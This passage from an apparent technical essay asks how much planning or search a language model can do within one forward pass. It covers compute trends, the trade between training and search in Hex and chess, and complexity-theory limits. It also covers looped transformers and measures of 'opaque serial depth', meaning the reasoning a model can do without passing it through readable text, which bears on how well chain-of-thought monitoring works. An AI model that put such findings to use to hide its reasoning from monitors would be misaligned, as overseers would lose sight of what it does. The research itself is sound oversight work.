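If training compute corresponds to learning or evolution instead, a single training run is closer to a lifetime of learning than to evolution. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* notes that the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, while the brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses. That is about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, too little for evolution to have set each synapse's strength individually. Evolution shaped the brain's general layout and ways of learning, and experience shaped much of the rest. Engineers likewise choose a network's layout and learning rule, and training sets the parameters. The match is loose, because a network starts from random numbers without a newborn's instincts, but learns from text that records what people already know.

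According to the same essay, an animal has to feed and carry every extra neuron, but there is no penalty for evolving slowly. This should favour a small brain refined over many generations. Developers make a similar trade-off when they train a small model past the Chinchilla-optimal point so that it will be cheap to run.

### The same ability for less compute

Training compute is an imperfect measure of ability because the same amount produces better results as researchers keep improving network designs, training data and training methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that this algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount.

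Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a higher figure, about sixfold a year. Their difficulty was that good models soon score close to 100% on any one benchmark, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. They therefore gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and assumed that

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

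where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks placed all the models on a single scale without assuming anything about their training compute.

The single scale is also the method's main weakness here. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that involves images. The yearly gain in planning may likewise be quite different from the average gain across many skills.

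Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some among the most capable in the world. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has clarified that the total includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

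Training with $10^{26}$ FLOPs takes about 170 times as much compute as Chinchilla used. Over the four years between Chinchilla and these models, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would compound to a factor of 81, and a sixfold gain to a factor of about 1,300. Better methods would have contributed somewhat less than the extra compute on the lower estimate, and far more on the higher one. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that a regulatory threshold of $10^{26}$ could miss some capable models. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of $10^{25}$.

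Algorithmic progress takes compute too, because researchers have to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. Doubling research compute alone would then speed up progress by about 37%. The formula $6ND$ covers one training run and omits these experiments, which can be expensive. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Testing many designs over time and discarding most of them resembles evolution more closely than any single training run does.

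One could instead compare models by their pretraining loss, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss on a fixed set of text falls with better methods as well as with more compute. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. It is also a poor measure of how well a model plans, because few tokens in ordinary text require planning.

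### Paying for search in advance

A developer can improve a system's planning by letting it search more when it acts, or by using more compute in training until the network's first judgement is good enough to make much of the search unnecessary.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this exchange in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Jones used AlphaZero, a method that trains a network on games it plays against itself. At each turn, a search program uses the network's estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network towards the search results, so the next search starts from better estimates and the parameters come to store the results of a great deal of search.

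Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying their depth, width and length of training, and played 2,800 saved versions against one another. Until play approached perfection, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that this rate was the same for every board size. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time.

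The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step up in board size, but the number of ways to fill the board grew much faster. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's piece, so that number grows by a factor of $3^{17}$, or about 130 million. The networks must have learned patterns that apply to many positions, because they could have trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

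In all these games, the search program examined a tree of 64 positions before each move. Jones then varied the size of the tree from one position to 512 on the largest board. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could manage with about 15 times less test-time compute and keep the same rating. This gives roughly

$$C_{\text{test}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.2}.$$

If a game-playing program needs to examine 450 positions before each move, one trained with 100 times as much compute could play equally well by examining two, provided each position takes the same compute to evaluate. More training can replace search only until one position is left, the current board. The program then chooses its move from the network's output for that board, without searching ahead.

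The result surprised Jones, who had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position the network might meet. However, a developer pays for training once and for search at every move, so ten times as much training would be wasteful for a single game but could save money over millions of games.

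Later work found similar regularities in other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) studied AlphaZero players in Connect Four and Pentago, and concluded that the best use of a fixed training budget is to train a larger network and stop long before it has finished improving. If the same law holds for Go and chess, the original AlphaZero networks were up to 100 times too small for the compute used to train them. But a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so it allows less search under a time limit.

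### Chess without a search program

The chess transformer from the first section is an extreme case of this exchange. Ruoss and colleagues had the Stockfish engine do nearly all the searching before training began, a job that would have taken 8,864 days on a single processor. They then trained the network on about 41 billion 79-token examples, many of them repeats. By the $6ND$ formula, training the largest network took about $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, less than 1% of Chinchilla's total. This figure excludes Stockfish's computation.

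Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between their networks and other chess programs, some of which they tested both with and without search:

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
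| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Larger transformers played better, but only when they had enough training data. With 10,000 training games, networks with seven million parameters or more began to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new positions. With 100,000 games or more, the overfitting disappeared and the larger networks outperformed the smaller ones.

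The table shows that training can replace a lot of search, but search still adds strength. Without search, Leela's network came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. Adding search to either network raised its rating by well over 400 points. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between programs, because the designs and training methods differ. Efficiency gains also affect this comparison. Ruoss and colleagues report that a later Leela transformer outperforms their own networks of similar size with less computation because of changes made specifically for chess.

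Even the largest transformer was weaker than Stockfish, the engine it learned from. Its Lichess blitz rating was 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs, about 400 points below Stockfish's rating against those programs. The two groups of opponents may not be comparable, and humans tend to resign lost games that a program would play on. A chess master who looked at the games also noticed occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do.

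Some of its weaknesses came from the lack of look-ahead. The network evaluated each position with no memory of any earlier plan. In a winning position, several moves could receive the top score, and it might switch from one winning plan to another without completing either. To fix this, the team had Stockfish choose the move when the network rated all of its five best moves above 99% and Stockfish agreed. The program that played on Lichess therefore had some help from search, but only in positions it was already winning.

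The Hex and chess results mean that more training compute can improve planning while reducing the need to search. Performance would rise with training compute if networks were learning to search internally, but also if they were learning judgements that make search unnecessary. Networks can do both, and researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside a chess network. We therefore cannot tell from a model's additional training alone whether it searches more or less than its predecessor.

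How far training can replace search probably depends on how familiar the problem is. Training improves judgement on the kinds of position that the data covers, while a search examines the current position even if the data contained nothing like it. In Alrasheed and colleagues' robot experiments, a few learned proposals did as well as a broad search on mostly familiar tasks, but much worse on unfamiliar ones.

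Ruoss and colleagues also varied depth, which training compute does not measure. They did this because a transformer might learn to carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers, and a deeper one would have room for more steps. They trained transformers of different depths with the same number of parameters, about nine million, by making the deeper ones narrower. The networks solved 54.7% of a smaller set of puzzles with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. By the $6ND$ formula, training all five on the same amount of data would have taken about the same compute for each.

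## Serial depth: how many dependent steps fit in one forward pass

Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks of equal size but different depths, and the one with eight layers solved almost twice as many puzzles as the one with four. The extra depth may have helped because following a line of moves takes a chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a deeper network can complete a longer chain before it produces an output. But more layers did not always help, since the network with two layers did better than the one with four, and the one with 32 did no better than the one with eight.

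An internal search can run only as many dependent steps as fit in one forward pass, because a longer search has to pass through written text.

### What counts as a layer

The obvious way to measure depth is to count layers. In a standard transformer, information that moves from one position in the text to a later one also moves up a layer, so a longer text does not lengthen the chain of layers. Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google, has 62 layers and can read 128,000 tokens. When it reads that many, it updates its lists of numbers about eight million times, but no chain of dependent updates is longer than 62.

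"Layer" has no fixed meaning. Attention and the small network that follows it could count as one layer or two. Most models also rescale their numbers before each of these parts, and some, including Gemma 3, rescale them again afterwards. These operations could count as layers too. Attention itself involves several dependent steps, since the network must compare positions before it can mix their contents. A designer could also add operations to each layer without changing the reported number of layers.

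In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah avoid this problem with a measure from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. They break the network's calculation into a circuit of simple gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Adding eight numbers therefore takes three steps, with four additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third. In general, adding $k$ numbers takes $\log_2 k$ steps, rounded up.

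The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. The depth of a network that computes a function $f$ is then

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P\,\in\,C}\ \text{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ is any circuit of moderate size that computes $f$, and $P$ is any path through that circuit. Taking the minimum means that the result depends on what the network computes and not on how an engineer chose to write it down. The limit on size rules out enormous lookup tables. A circuit could reproduce any function in few steps by storing the answer to every possible input, but for $n$ yes-or-no inputs it would need $2^n$ entries.

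Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. The depth of any valid circuit is an upper bound on the minimum depth, and all the figures below are such bounds. A bound of 5,000 means that 5,000 dependent steps are enough to compute the function. Fewer might be enough, and the trained network might use few of them for anything that resembles search.

### Nine steps in a two-layer network

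Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and sets negative sums to zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Set negatives to zero | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
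| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

The network has two hidden layers but takes nine steps. Wider layers add steps because they have longer sums, but the effect is small. If the hidden layers were 256 times as wide, with 1,024 units each instead of four, the second hidden layer would take 12 steps and the output 11. The total would be 25 steps, less than three times as many.

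The same accounting works for a language model, although the sums are much longer. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. In 22 of them, each position can draw only on the nearest 512 tokens, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues count 169 steps for each of these layers. In the other four, a position can draw on the whole text, which takes 181 steps at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Converting tokens to numbers at the start and back to probabilities at the end takes another 48 steps:

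$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 + 48 = 4{,}490.$$

Larger models in the family have more steps, mostly because they have more layers:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | Steps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

The number of steps per layer hardly changes, so layer count is a good guide to serial depth within one model family. Text length matters even less. For the 1B model, each doubling of the text adds eight steps, so going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 adds only 40. A model given a longer and harder planning problem therefore gets almost no extra steps to solve it.

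Most of these thousands of steps are additions inside long sums, and following a single arrow on a graph could take a whole layer or more, so the steps do not amount to thousands of moves in a search.

### Depth between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate opaque serial depth by joining a model's successive forward passes into one circuit, marking some points as readable and measuring the longest path between them. If every token counts as readable, no opaque path is longer than one forward pass, so the Gemma figures are also bounds on opaque serial depth.

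This measure requires a definition of "readable". Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether a person could answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, or whether training pushed the output there to resemble human writing. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposes a more mechanical rule. A point is readable if the output there consists of tokens whose meanings the model first learned from human material, provided that developers have not since turned those tokens into a code for something else. Under this rule, a model's written reasoning counts as readable even if later training makes it garbled. A low figure therefore means that long reasoning must pass through text, but people may not be able to follow that text.

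Engineers can apply the rule before they train a model because it depends on the design and the training plan, but this also limits what the rule can show about search. Two models with the same design have the same depth, even if one searches and the other has learned nothing.

### How the rules change the count

Redwood Research also counts steps differently and gets a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the other figure. It lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, as long as the whole circuit has no more than $10^{26}$ gates. One gate can then multiply two numbers by fixed weights and add the results, which takes two steps under the other rules. Gemma's internal numbers have 16 bits, so two fit into one 32-bit value, and a gate can combine four numbers at the start of a long sum. Redwood also computes the rescaling factors in parallel with other work.

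With these savings, each of the 22 short-range layers takes 73 steps (45 for attention and 28 for the small network after it), and each of the other four takes 79. Producing the output token takes 32:

$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954.$$

Both calculations use the same model, so a depth figure means little without the rules used to count it. Even under the same rules, a quick estimate can differ from a careful one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program for automating their count gives bounds about 28% higher than their hand calculations because it misses some shortcuts. Redwood recommends that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth.

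For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

$$\text{depth} \approx n\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width, $T$ the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B it gives 1,976, close to the detailed count. Doubling the width of that model would roughly quadruple its parameters but add only four steps to each layer, or about 5% to its depth. Using the same extra parameters to quadruple the number of layers would quadruple its depth.

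Some operations raise the step count without contributing to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 61 layers, runs a procedure twice in each layer that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. Under Redwood Research's rules, each run takes about 100 steps, so together they add 12,200, more than the rest of the longest path. The procedure has no learned parameters and works on very few numbers, so it could not carry out a search. Redwood regards the high figure as a flaw in its measure. However, leaving out the rescaling shortens the longest path by only 25%, presumably because another long path runs alongside it.

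Brown-Cohen and colleagues used their program on a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active, and got a depth of 4,096. For the dense Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters, they got 11,268. They infer that using experts probably reduces depth. Experts should add little depth because they run in parallel. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and the calculation used a text length of 512 tokens for it and 128,000 for Gemma.

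### Why depth grows slowly

Redwood Research finds that depth across open models grows roughly as the number of active parameters to the power of 0.26. On this trend, a model with ten times as many active parameters is about 1.8 times as deep, and one with a hundred times as many is about 3.3 times as deep. Depth grows a little faster in the Gemma family, where a model with 27 times the parameters is about 2.6 times as deep.

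Depth is likely to grow slowly because a transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width. If designers kept the ratio of width to layers fixed, the number of layers would grow as the cube root of the parameter count, a power of about 0.33. The observed power is lower, which suggests that they have put slightly more of the extra parameters into width.

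Depth grows even more slowly with training compute. Under the Chinchilla law, a hundredfold increase in compute means ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, so depth rises by a factor of only about 1.8. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Redwood Research calculates that at that rate, depth would increase by about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

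Companies rarely publish the depth of their best models, but OpenAI gave a rough limit on 2 September 2026 (IT之家, *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议*, 2026). As Fortune (2026) recounts, The Information had reported that OpenAI's model Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that runs some layers more than once. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computation graphs of the company's most advanced models, including Astra, are less than twice as deep as that of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

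This allows for more change than it might seem, because Redwood Research thinks the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Even a doubling would equal several years of growth in depth at the usual rate. Still, language models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, and a twofold or threefold increase in depth is small compared with the growth in their training compute. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than longer chains of steps within a forward pass.

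### Problems that more width cannot shorten

Slow growth in depth matters for planning if planning needs many dependent steps. Some calculations need few, such as checking whether most voters said yes. A large enough team of counters can divide up a million ballots and finish almost as quickly as with a thousand. In other calculations, many steps need the results of earlier ones. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares many easy Sudoku puzzles with a single hard one. Both may take the same total work, but extra helpers speed up only the easy puzzles, because in the hard one each square depends on others.

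Complexity theorists sort problems by how the depth of a circuit must grow with the length of the input. TC⁰, the easiest class for our purposes, contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of steps, however long the input. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These gates are more powerful than the ones in the Gemma count. Each can take any number of inputs, and some output 1 whenever more than half of their inputs are 1, so a single gate can compute the result of the vote.

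A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer does a fixed number of such steps. Earlier proofs, which Liu and colleagues review, show that a transformer with limited numerical precision can decide only problems in TC⁰ in one forward pass. This remains true even if the network's width grows with input length, as long as it grows no faster than a fixed power of that length.

A larger class, TC, also allows the number of steps to grow with the input's length, but no faster than some fixed power of the length's logarithm. For an input of a million symbols, the logarithm is about 20 and its square about 400. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC. No circuit of moderate size can solve such a problem within that limit on steps, however much it computes in parallel.

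The standard candidate for an inherently serial problem is the circuit value problem. Given a diagram of connected logic gates and the values of its inputs, the task is to find the last gate's output. Working through the gates in order is easy, but each gate's output depends on the gates that feed it, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. The problem is P-complete, which means that it is in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps, and that any other problem in P can be quickly translated into it. A fast parallel method for any P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

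### The argument that planning needs serial steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply these ideas to planning, using a theorem about Markov decision processes, which are planning problems with an element of chance. In each state, the planner chooses an action, which leads to each possible next state with a known probability. Each step brings a reward or a penalty, and the aim is to find the best action for every state. The example graph from the first section becomes a Markov decision process if choosing A leads to A with probability 0.9 and to W with probability 0.1.

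The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In one forward pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, even if it is very wide.
2. Finding the best actions in a Markov decision process is P-complete, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*.
3. Some problems in P are outside TC, so no P-complete problem is in TC, let alone in TC⁰.
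4. Therefore no transformer with a fixed number of layers can find the best actions for every Markov decision process in one forward pass.

More parameters would not help unless they came as extra layers, or the network became impossibly wide.

Even a planner that doesn't need the very best action can't always rely on a quick approximation. Liu and colleagues support this with a theorem about an artificial game. The player sees a diagram of logic gates with its inputs filled in, and a separate chain of $k$ gates that all output 1. The player first picks a gate from either the diagram or the chain, and the other one disappears. The player can then pick more gates, one at a time. At the end, the reward is the depth of the deepest chosen gate if every chosen gate outputs 1, and zero otherwise.

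The diagram is the better first choice if the 1s reach deeper than $k$ into it. Otherwise the chain is at least as good. Even a rough estimate of how deep the 1s reach, within any fixed factor, is P-complete to compute. Suppose that some fast parallel player always earned at least a tenth of the best possible reward. Offering it the same diagram against chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 gates and so on, in parallel, would show where it switches from the diagram to the chain. The switching point would give a rough estimate of the depth, and so a fast parallel method for a P-complete problem. If the third premise is true, no such player exists. The same argument works for any other fraction of the best reward.

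### Where the argument stops

Both theorems are worst-case results, so they guarantee only that a shallow planner will fail on some problems, which may be rare or contrived. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method might handle most practical cases, and that an approximate answer may often be good enough. Their game shows that good approximations are sometimes impossible for a parallel planner, but it does not show this for ordinary planning problems.

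Most complexity theorists believe the third premise, that TC and P are different, but nobody has proved it. Liu and colleagues note that their distinction between parallel and serial problems would not hold if the two were the same.

Chance also affects whether planning can be done in parallel. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that when the outcome of every action is certain, a parallel computer can find the best actions very quickly. The original example graph is of this kind, so their theorem gives no reason to think that searching it takes many dependent steps. The game with logic gates also involves no chance, yet it is inherently serial. The two results are compatible because Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis assume that the input lists every state, whereas a state in the game is a set of chosen gates, and there are far too many sets to list. Planning without chance can therefore still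 be serial when a short set of rules describes a vast number of situations, as in chess.

Some planning problems are so hard that total computation is a bigger obstacle than depth. If the number of possibilities to check doubles with every additional move, the total computation may become too large long before the number of dependent steps does.

A network can also avoid serial steps at inference if training has already carried them out, as with the chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. Liu and colleagues point out that a slow, serial learning process might discover a good policy and compress it into a faster one. Such a network may still do badly in the worst case, but a developer might accept this if such cases are rare.

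The conclusion applies to inputs that grow without limit. Although no fixed number of layers is enough for every Markov decision process, 60 might be enough for any that a person would ever write down. Whether this limit matters for real models depends on how many layers a problem of a given size requires.

### Doubling the distance at every round

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal work out such a number for graph connectivity, the problem of whether a path leads from one vertex to another. Following one arrow at a time, it takes 1,000 steps to reach a vertex 1,000 arrows away. Their transformer needs only ten rounds because it joins paths together instead of extending them one arrow at a time.

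Let $B_r(i,j)$ mean that, after $r$ rounds, the network has found a path from vertex $i$ to vertex $j$. At the start, it knows only the arrows themselves, and that every vertex reaches itself. In each round, it looks for a midpoint $k$:

$$B_{r+1}(i,j) \iff B_r(i,k) \text{ and } B_r(k,j) \text{ for some } k.$$

If the network has found all paths of up to four arrows, it can find all paths of up to eight in the next round by joining two of those paths end to end. The maximum path length doubles each round.

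On the example graph, the network starts with single arrows such as A→B and B→C. The first round joins these into longer paths, including one from A to C and one from B to G. The second round finds a path from A to G by way of B. By then the network has also followed the other branch from W to Z and found no path from W to G. A network that used these results to choose A over W would be searching internally by the definition in the first section, and would do so in two rounds although the look-ahead is four.

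Each round takes two layers. In the first, the network checks every possible combination of start, midpoint and end. In the second, it records which pairs of vertices have at least one working midpoint. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses another 17 layers at the beginning to organise the input and one at the end to read off the answer, so a graph of $n$ vertices requires

$$18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

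layers. For 128 vertices this is $18 + 2 \times 7 = 32$, the depth of many small language models. A model with 80 layers could in principle handle 2.1 billion vertices.

This method requires an enormous amount of parallel work. The network needs $n^2$ tokens for the map and another $n^3$ blank tokens, called padding, to work through the combinations of start, midpoint and end. For 128 vertices, that means about two million blank tokens. A model that could read a million tokens would have room for only 99 vertices, for which 32 layers are already enough. With 2.1 billion vertices, it would need about $10^{28}$ blank tokens. A large model using this method would therefore reach its limit on tokens long before its limit on layers.

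A network could save space by following arrows outwards from the start, one step per round, and keeping track only of the vertices it has reached. But it would need as many rounds as the path has arrows. So how far ahead a network of a given depth can look depends partly on its method and how much space it has.

Merrill and Sabharwal also make some favourable assumptions. In their model, attention puts all its weight on the positions that match best, whereas real attention spreads some weight over the rest. Some of the model's attention heads can also attend to later positions in the text, which is not possible in most language models. Finally, they prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them.

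Even with these caveats, the result weakens the argument about planning. Complexity theorists believe that graph connectivity lies outside TC⁰, so any fixed number of layers should fail on large enough graphs. But the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the graph's size, and seven doublings are enough to cover 128 vertices. Making the network wider is a poor substitute for adding layers, because with a fixed number of layers the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input's length.

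If TC and P are different, a network whose depth grows logarithmically with input length cannot solve P-complete problems such as the circuit value problem. Doubling works on graphs because the network can join two paths without knowing what came before them. In a circuit of logic gates, a gate's output depends on values the network has not yet computed, so the network has no partial results to join in advance.

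### Five more layers or 470 times the width

Merrill and Sabharwal compared depth and width in trained networks on a different problem, keeping track of a series of shuffles. Each shuffle is one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps, a set called $A_5$. The network reads a sequence of these shuffles and, after each one, must name the single rearrangement equivalent to all the shuffles so far.

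A shallow network could take a shortcut on a simpler tracking task. For example, it could tell whether a light that started off is on after many flips of a switch by counting the flips in any order and checking whether the total is odd. With $A_5$ the order matters, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut. The best known parallel method combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, much like the doubling of paths on a graph. Eight shuffles take three rounds, and 1,024 take ten.

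The team trained transformers on 100 million sequences of length up to 1,024. One group of networks had a width of 512 and 6 to 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and a width of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024. For each size, the team trained several networks and recorded the longest sequence length, $n$, that the best one could track with at least 95% accuracy.

When Merrill and Sabharwal varied the number of layers, $d$, the results fell close to the line

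$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8.$$

When they varied the width, $w$, the results fell close to

$$n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7.$$

A network with six layers and a width of 512 belongs to both groups, so the two lines should give the same result for it. Both predict that it can track about 23 shuffles.

Suppose a developer wants to go from 64 shuffles to 128. By the first line, 64 shuffles take $4.8 \times 6 - 15.8 = 13.0$ layers and 128 take $4.8 \times 7 - 15.8 = 17.8$, so about five more layers are enough. Both depths are within the range the team tested.

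By the second line, a six-layer network needs a width of

$$w = 2^{(64+41.7)/7.2} \approx 26{,}000$$

to track 64 shuffles, and a width of about 12 million to track 128. The width has to grow by a factor of about 470. At that width, the usual formula for transformers gives more than ten quadrillion parameters, while the 18-layer network would have about 57 million.

The figures for width are extrapolations and could be far off. The widest network tested had a width of 1,024, for which the line predicts only 30 shuffles. Four widths are too few to show that the trend continues to 26,000, let alone 12 million. Within the range tested, doubling the width let a six-layer network track only about seven more shuffles, while adding five layers doubled the number it could track.

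Merrill and Sabharwal had proved that four extra layers for each doubling can be enough, which is close to the 4.8 that the trained networks needed.

A network that could track shuffles could work out where one sequence of actions leads. To search, it would also have to do this for several sequences and compare the results. This need not add much depth, because the network can follow the sequences in parallel, but it does require enough width to represent them separately.

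Networks that choose actions provide more direct but less controlled evidence. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kevin Wang's group on networks that control simulated bodies. For a humanoid, the most complicated of the three bodies shown, a network with eight layers of width 256 did better than one with four layers of width 4,096, which had more than 100 times as many hidden-layer parameters. The extra layers may have helped the network predict the consequences of its movements, but they may equally have helped it recognise its current posture, which requires no search.

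## Recurrent iterations: more steps from the same parameters

Adding layers to a transformer normally adds parameters, so a deeper network can store more as well as take more steps. A looped transformer separates these two effects by running some of its layers several times in each forward pass.

### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped language model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two opening layers turn the text into internal numbers, a block of four layers processes those numbers repeatedly, and two closing layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token:

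$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

Here $x$ is the text, $P$, $R$ and $C$ are the opening layers, the repeated block and the closing layers, and $s_i$ is the network's internal state after $i$ of the $r$ iterations. The state starts as random numbers. With $r = 32$, the computation passes through $2 + 32 \times 4 + 2 = 132$ layers, although the network has eight. The block's four layers have about 1.5 billion parameters, so a network with 132 separate layers of the same width would need about 50 billion.

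The block receives $e$ again on every iteration, so it doesn't have to preserve the original text in its own state. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) removed this connection from a small looped model in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, and the model failed to train. Geiping and colleagues also varied the number of iterations at random during training, averaging about 32, so that the finished network could run for more or fewer iterations.

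Running a four-layer block 32 times takes as much arithmetic as running 128 separate layers once. But looping does not raise the limit on what the network can store.

This design suits search, which often repeats one operation many times. For example, a single block could carry out all the rounds of the doubling method from the previous section, once some initial layers had organised the list of arrows.

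### Slow neurons and the hundred-step argument

The brain also reuses its circuits. Geiping and colleagues point out that a lot of thought happens through recurrent firing patterns before a person says the first word of an answer.

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued in 1982 that the speed of neurons limits how many steps such activity can involve. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs and influence the next neuron, and a person can recognise a picture and press a button in about half a second. If each step takes five milliseconds, there is time for at most $500/5 = 100$ steps in a row. They were arguing against theories that modelled the mind on the computer programs of the time, which needed far more than a hundred steps for such tasks.

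The argument shows that quick responses must rely heavily on parallel work, and it suggests that brain size is a poor measure of serial depth. Neuron speed and the available time limit the number of serial steps, so a larger brain gets no more steps in the same half-second. It may get fewer, because its signals have further to travel.

Slower thinking allows time for many more steps. Someone who considers a chess move for ten minutes has time for about 120,000 steps of five milliseconds each. The argument also gives no way to convert neural steps into layers, so the hundred steps are not comparable with Huginn's 132 layers. It gives no way to measure reuse either, because a hundred steps could pass through a hundred groups of neurons once each or through ten groups ten times each.

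### What one more iteration is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues measured how well repeated layers can replace separate ones. They trained 116 models in which every token passed through 20 layers: two at the start, 16 in the middle and two at the end. Depending on the model, the middle was 16 separate layers, a block of eight run twice, a block of four run four times, or a block of two run eight times. Models of the same width therefore did nearly the same amount of computation per token, but those with repeated layers had fewer parameters.

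They fitted the results with a version of the Chinchilla law:

$$L = E + A\,\big(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}}\big)^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}.$$

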